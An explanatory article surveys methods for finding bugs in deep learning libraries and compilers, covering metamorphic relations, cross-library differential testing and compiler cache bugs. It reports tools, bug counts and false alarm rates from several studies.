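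A fixed tolerance is too loose for small numbers. With a tolerance of 0.001, a test passes even if softmax returns 0 for a probability that should be 0.0004. But programs often take the logarithm of a probability next, which here gives minus infinity instead of −7.8.

One of the bugs that Duan and colleagues found shows how a relation can miss a bug for this reason. The function erfinv is the inverse of the error function, erf. For the largest 32-bit number below 1, TensorFlow's erfinv returned infinity, although the correct value is about 3.83. Applying erf to the result should give back the original input. But erf of infinity is 1, which differs from the input by only 0.00000006, so this check would pass at any of the tolerances above. Comparing erfinv with a correct version in another library exposes the bug.

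*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds stricter rules for such cases. Its tool, Rondo, reports a failure if one result is zero and the other is not, or if NaN or infinity appears in different places in the two results. It also compares the results' shapes and number formats. On 50,074 labelled test cases, these rules raised the number of correctly detected failures from 382 to 487 without adding to the three false alarms.

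### Functions that should agree

EAGLE (Wang, Lutellier and colleagues, 2022) builds pairs of small operator graphs that should compute the same thing. Its 16 rules concern optimisation, data formats and the properties of particular functions, according to *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). For example, a program can store a picture's colour channels before or after its pixel positions, and an operator should return the same numbers either way. Another tool, Meta, found one bug in PyTorch and one in Huawei's MindSpore library by switching between these formats.

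EAGLE's creators reported 25 bugs. Mu, Zhai and colleagues exclude one as a false alarm and classify the other 24 as 19 inconsistent results and five crashes. When they ran EAGLE on newer library versions, it produced 22 bug reports. Eight were false alarms, developers confirmed four, and ten were awaiting a decision.

People had to write EAGLE's rules, but Deng and Wei (2022), in *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference*, present a tool that infers relations automatically. Their tool, DeepREL, works in four steps:

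1. It compares the documentation of a library's functions to find pairs that seem to do similar things.
2. It writes code that passes the inputs of one function to the other.
3. It runs both functions on recorded inputs that are known to work, and keeps the pair only if the results agree.
4. It alters the inputs at random and reports any disagreement.

For a set of inputs D, two functions S and T are equivalent in value if

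S(x) = T(x) for every x in D.

DeepREL also uses a weaker relation, which requires only that both functions succeed, both return an error or both crash. It cannot detect wrong numerical values, but it can compare functions that are meant to give different results. For example, average pooling takes the mean of each small region of an image and maximum pooling takes the largest value, but an input that works for one should work for the other.

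DeepREL found 4,290 such pairs in PyTorch and 8,808 in TensorFlow. It detected 162 bugs, 106 of which developers confirmed as previously unknown. These included 13.5 per cent of the high-priority bugs reported for PyTorch over three months.

The third step relies on the library under test, which limits what DeepREL can find. If a function returns wrong results for ordinary inputs, it disagrees with its partner on the recorded inputs, and DeepREL drops the pair. The method therefore works best for bugs that appear only with unusual inputs. DeepREL can also raise false alarms, because two functions may agree on every recorded input and legitimately differ on others.

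Deng and Wei call their method differential testing because they treat each function as a separate program. They note that researchers who treat the whole software system as the program have called similar work metamorphic testing. The name matters less than whether the two functions being compared share code. PyTorch offers ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, both as a network layer and as a plain function, and the layer calls the function. If the function is wrong, both return the same wrong answer, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

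### Rewriting a network without changing its output

Testing functions one at a time can miss faults that arise when an optimiser or compiler combines them. To find these faults, testers rewrite a whole network in a way that should not change its output, then run both versions and compare the results.

Xiao and colleagues used this method in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning Compilers* (2022). Their tool, MT-DLComp, creates variants of a network. As Ge and colleagues describe them, these variants should agree with the original for selected inputs. Requiring agreement only for those inputs gives the tester more ways to change the network. For example, if a layer returns 5 for a certain picture, the tester can subtract 5 from a copy of that output and add the result, which is zero, elsewhere in the network. The compiler can't remove the extra steps because the result may not be zero for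 other pictures.

*TorchProbe* (2023) instead requires the rewritten program to agree with the original for every valid input. One rewrite replaces an operation on a whole array with a loop over its parts. Another changes the values in an array and later restores them.

Mu, Zhai and colleagues' tool, ModelMeta, inserts extra layers and cancels their effect. It takes the outputs a and b of two existing layers and calculates one of these expressions:

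- −(a + b)²
- |a + b| − |a| − |b|
- | |a| − |b| | − |a + b|
- a + (−a)

None of the first three expressions can be positive, so ReLU turns them into zero. The fourth is already zero. ModelMeta multiplies this zero by the output of the inserted layers and adds the product to the original network. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, the first expression is −25, and ReLU returns 0. If the inserted layers return 7, the product is 0 × 7 = 0, so the network's output should not change.

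Ordinary rounding doesn't invalidate these relations, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. But if the inserted layers produce a number too large to store, it becomes infinity, and multiplying infinity by 0 gives NaN. The output then changes even though the library is working correctly.

Multiplying by zero also hides errors. If an inserted layer returns 7 when it should return 6, the product is still zero and the test passes. Comparing outputs therefore detects few arithmetic errors in the inserted layers, except those that produce NaN or infinity. It is better at detecting faults in how the library combines operators or in the steps that should produce the zero.

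Mu, Zhai and colleagues used ModelMeta to test PyTorch, MindSpore and ONNX, a system for moving models between libraries. They started from 17 networks, including image classifiers, object detectors and the language model GPT-2. ModelMeta also measures running time and memory use.

| Kind of fault | Reports | False alarms | Confirmed | Awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 13 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
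| Crash | 20 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Use of memory or GPU | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 12 | 27 | 4 |

Developers had fixed 11 of the 27 confirmed bugs. One wrong output came from PyTorch's ReLU6 function, which turned NaN into zero. This can hide an earlier failure, because the output looks like an ordinary number.

Exact relations remove one cause of false alarms, because nobody has to judge whether a picture is still recognisable, but the false alarm rate was still 28 per cent. Some false alarms came from a misconfigured computer, and others from abnormal values or safety checks in the library. EAGLE's rate in the same study was 36 per cent.

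One of the speed bugs is debatable. A VGG16 network took 0.04 seconds for five runs, but 11.59 seconds after ModelMeta switched on torch.compile. Compiling adds time at the start and saves time only over many runs, so a fairer test would have timed the later runs separately. The developers still accepted the report and agreed that the process needed improvement.

### Compilers that reuse old code

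The compiler torch.compile records the operators in a running Python program, then generates faster code for them. Li and colleagues collected 116 silent torch.compile bugs that developers had confirmed and explained. In 44 of them, the compiler transformed an operator incorrectly or generated incorrect code for it. Another 39 involved memory, and 23 involved recording the program.

The most common subtype, with 25 bugs, involved in-place operations, which overwrite an array instead of creating a new one. If two variables share memory, changing one changes the other, and the compiler must track this. *TorchProbe*'s method of altering values and restoring them is a natural way to test such operations.

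Li and colleagues then tried five existing testing tools on a benchmark of these silent bugs. Together, the tools detected only 33.8 per cent of the bugs, and none of those that occurred while recording the program. Recording bugs often depend on steps that perform no calculation, and the tools did not generate such steps. Li and colleagues' own tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to add known bug-triggering patterns to existing tests. It found 23 new silent bugs. Developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

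Some compiler bugs appear only after an earlier call. Compilers save the code they generate for later use and may reuse it when it no longer applies. In one PyTorch bug that Ge and colleagues describe, a program first ran a function that added 6 and 3 and correctly returned 9. It then ran a similar function that should have multiplied them, but the compiler reused the code for addition and returned 9 instead of 18.

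Rondo looks for such bugs by running a sequence of calls in three ways: without compiling, with compiling but no saved code, and with code saved from earlier calls. Ge and colleagues applied it to PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore and JAX and found 117 bugs, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. They reported 39 of the 117 to developers, who confirmed 35 and fixed 18.

The next table shows how many failing test cases each additional check detected. Several test cases can come from the same bug.

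| Checks used | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 31 | 0 |
| Also compare the uncompiled run with the run using saved code | 354 | 3 |
| Also compare with a compiled run without saved code | 382 | 3 |
| Also compare structure, number formats and special values | 487 | 3 |
| Also apply six semantic checks | 539 | 4 |

The semantic checks can find errors that all three runs share. One of the six uses mathematical identities, so identities account for at most 52 of the 539 detections. Rondo found most of the other failures by comparing the compiled program with the uncompiled one, which it can do without knowing what the program should compute.

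Saved compiled code also affects metamorphic tests, because testers usually run the source and follow-up inputs one after the other. TensorFlow, for example, reused the same compiled code for +0 and −0, although some functions treat them differently (1/x gives +∞ for +0 and −∞ for −0). The result of the second call therefore depended on which zero came first. Testers can detect this by running each pair in both orders and clearing the saved code between runs.

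Comparing only outputs can miss bugs in software that also trains networks. In another PyTorch bug, a user ran a model without computing gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. After the user switched them on, the compiled model still returned the correct output but no gradients, so the weights could not be trained.

Testers can often use a relation between a function's outputs to derive a second one for its gradients. If a function satisfies f(x + c) = f(x) for all x, its gradients at x + c and x must also be equal. If it satisfies f(kx) = f(x) for all x, k times the gradient at kx must equal the gradient at x. These checks cover only a single step, but training repeats the calculation thousands of times, and small errors within the tolerance may add up.

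### Comparing one library with another

Differential testing avoids some of these problems because independently written libraries are less likely to contain the same bug. Duan and colleagues' tool, XAMT, matches functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, JAX, MindSpore, PaddlePaddle and Chainer by their names and parameters. It then checks that the matched functions agree on an ordinary input and searches for unusual inputs on which they differ.

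XAMT found 72 discrepancies, including four crashes. Developers confirmed 25 and fixed 23 of those. Another 41 reports, including all 27 about MindSpore, were still awaiting a decision, and six had other outcomes.

In one confirmed case, JAX built a Toeplitz matrix from inputs that included one NaN and filled the entire matrix with NaN. Each diagonal of a Toeplitz matrix repeats a single value, so the NaN should have affected only its own diagonal. A metamorphic relation could also have exposed this bug, since changing one input value must leave the other diagonals unchanged. The tester would have had to include NaN among the test values, which many methods avoid doing.

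Testing tools have good reason to avoid NaN and infinity. Correct implementations may treat these values differently, and up to 41 per cent of bug reports from earlier tools could be false alarms as a result. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *NNSMITH*, found that NaN or infinity occurred in 56.8 per cent of their randomly generated 20-operator networks when they used PyTorch's default weights. Their tool adjusts a network's inputs and weights until every operator returns ordinary numbers, which works for 98 per cent of networks, and then compares the compiled network with a reference version. It found 72 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 58, but by design it excludes the special values that exposed the JAX bug.

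Another common form of differential testing runs the same function on a CPU and a GPU. Duan and colleagues ran 50 of XAMT's failing inputs on both processors, and none gave different results. They also ran DeepREL on the 11 bugs within its scope, and it rediscovered one. These comparisons favour XAMT because they start from bugs that XAMT found. Starting from DeepREL's 162 bugs might have made XAMT look equally limited. All four bugs that developers confirmed in the newer EAGLE run involved wrong values that differed between CPU and GPU.

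Zhang and colleagues report that comparing CPU and GPU results could not have detected 30 of the 31 silent bugs that TransFuzz found in PyTorch. But they define silent bugs broadly. Seven of the 31 were misleading messages, which would not normally be revealed by checking a numerical identity or comparing processors. Another 14 were functions that did not behave as expected. For example, some random-number settings stopped working after compilation.

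Cross-library testing needs a matching function in another library. XAMT considered 20,202 pairs of functions but could not call both functions with the same input in 7,163 of them. It rejected another 1,448, including 184 in which both functions ran but returned different results. None of these 184 differences was enough evidence of a bug. Most came from functions that only seemed to match or used different default settings. A relation within one library can test a function that no other library offers, and it avoids such differences between libraries.

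Two libraries may also share code. Duan and colleagues ran Keras on top of TensorFlow, so a TensorFlow bug could affect both, and agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct. An identity such as softmax(x + c) = softmax(x) may still reveal a shared fault if adding c changes the error.

### Which bugs developers consider important

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, asked whether testing tools find the bugs that matter to developers. The tools they studied use differential testing. Each tool alters a network, usually in a way that changes its output, and compares how different libraries run the altered version.

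Six volunteers classified 3,000 high-priority reports, 1,000 each from PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore.

| Subject of the report | Share |
|---|---|
| Crashes | 25.7% |
| Faulty or missing functions | 17.4% |
| Slow running or poor training results | 16.0% |
| Use of memory and processors | 15.6% |
| Installation and deployment | 11.7% |
| Wrong output | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 3.6% |

Metamorphic relations mainly address wrong outputs, which make up only a tenth of these reports. That share may understate their importance, because users can report only the faults they notice. Wrong outputs are easier to notice in a compiler, since the user can run the same model without it. Li and colleagues attribute 41 per cent of the high-priority reports about torch.compile to silent wrong outputs.

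The priority ratings are also less uniform than they appear, because Mu, Wang and colleagues used urgency labels for PyTorch and MindSpore but the general bug label for TensorFlow. They justify using the general label with a manual check of 1,500 TensorFlow reports, of which over 90 per cent seemed to have high priority.

The existing tools had found 34 bugs of the kinds developers consider important, and developers confirmed 13 as high priority. Fifteen of the 34 were wrong outputs, 14 were faulty or missing functions, two concerned memory and one concerned speed. Developers had ignored many other reports or rated them trivial because the tests were too far from real use.

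The number of reports can also be misleading. One tool, COMET, reported 320 crashes, but they came from only six distinct bugs, three of which developers confirmed. None of the three tools that Mu, Wang and colleagues ran found a new inconsistency between the libraries' outputs, which may be partly because the threshold was lenient. For the 11 networks they added, the difference between two libraries had to grow about a thousandfold from one layer to the next, for example from 0.00001 to 0.01, to count as a bug.

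Mu, Wang and colleagues then modified COMET to monitor speed and memory use as well. This version found seven new bugs, all of which developers confirmed. In one, a MindSpore function that flattens an array into a single row ran 46 per cent slower than its PyTorch counterpart, although it presumably returned the right numbers.

Testers can't detect such a fault with an identity between outputs, but they can write relations about resource use. For example, a program that runs the same network 1,000 times should need no more memory at the end than after the first ten runs, and a steady increase would indicate a leak. Speed is harder to test this way because running times vary even when nothing has changed, so testers have to compare groups of runs.
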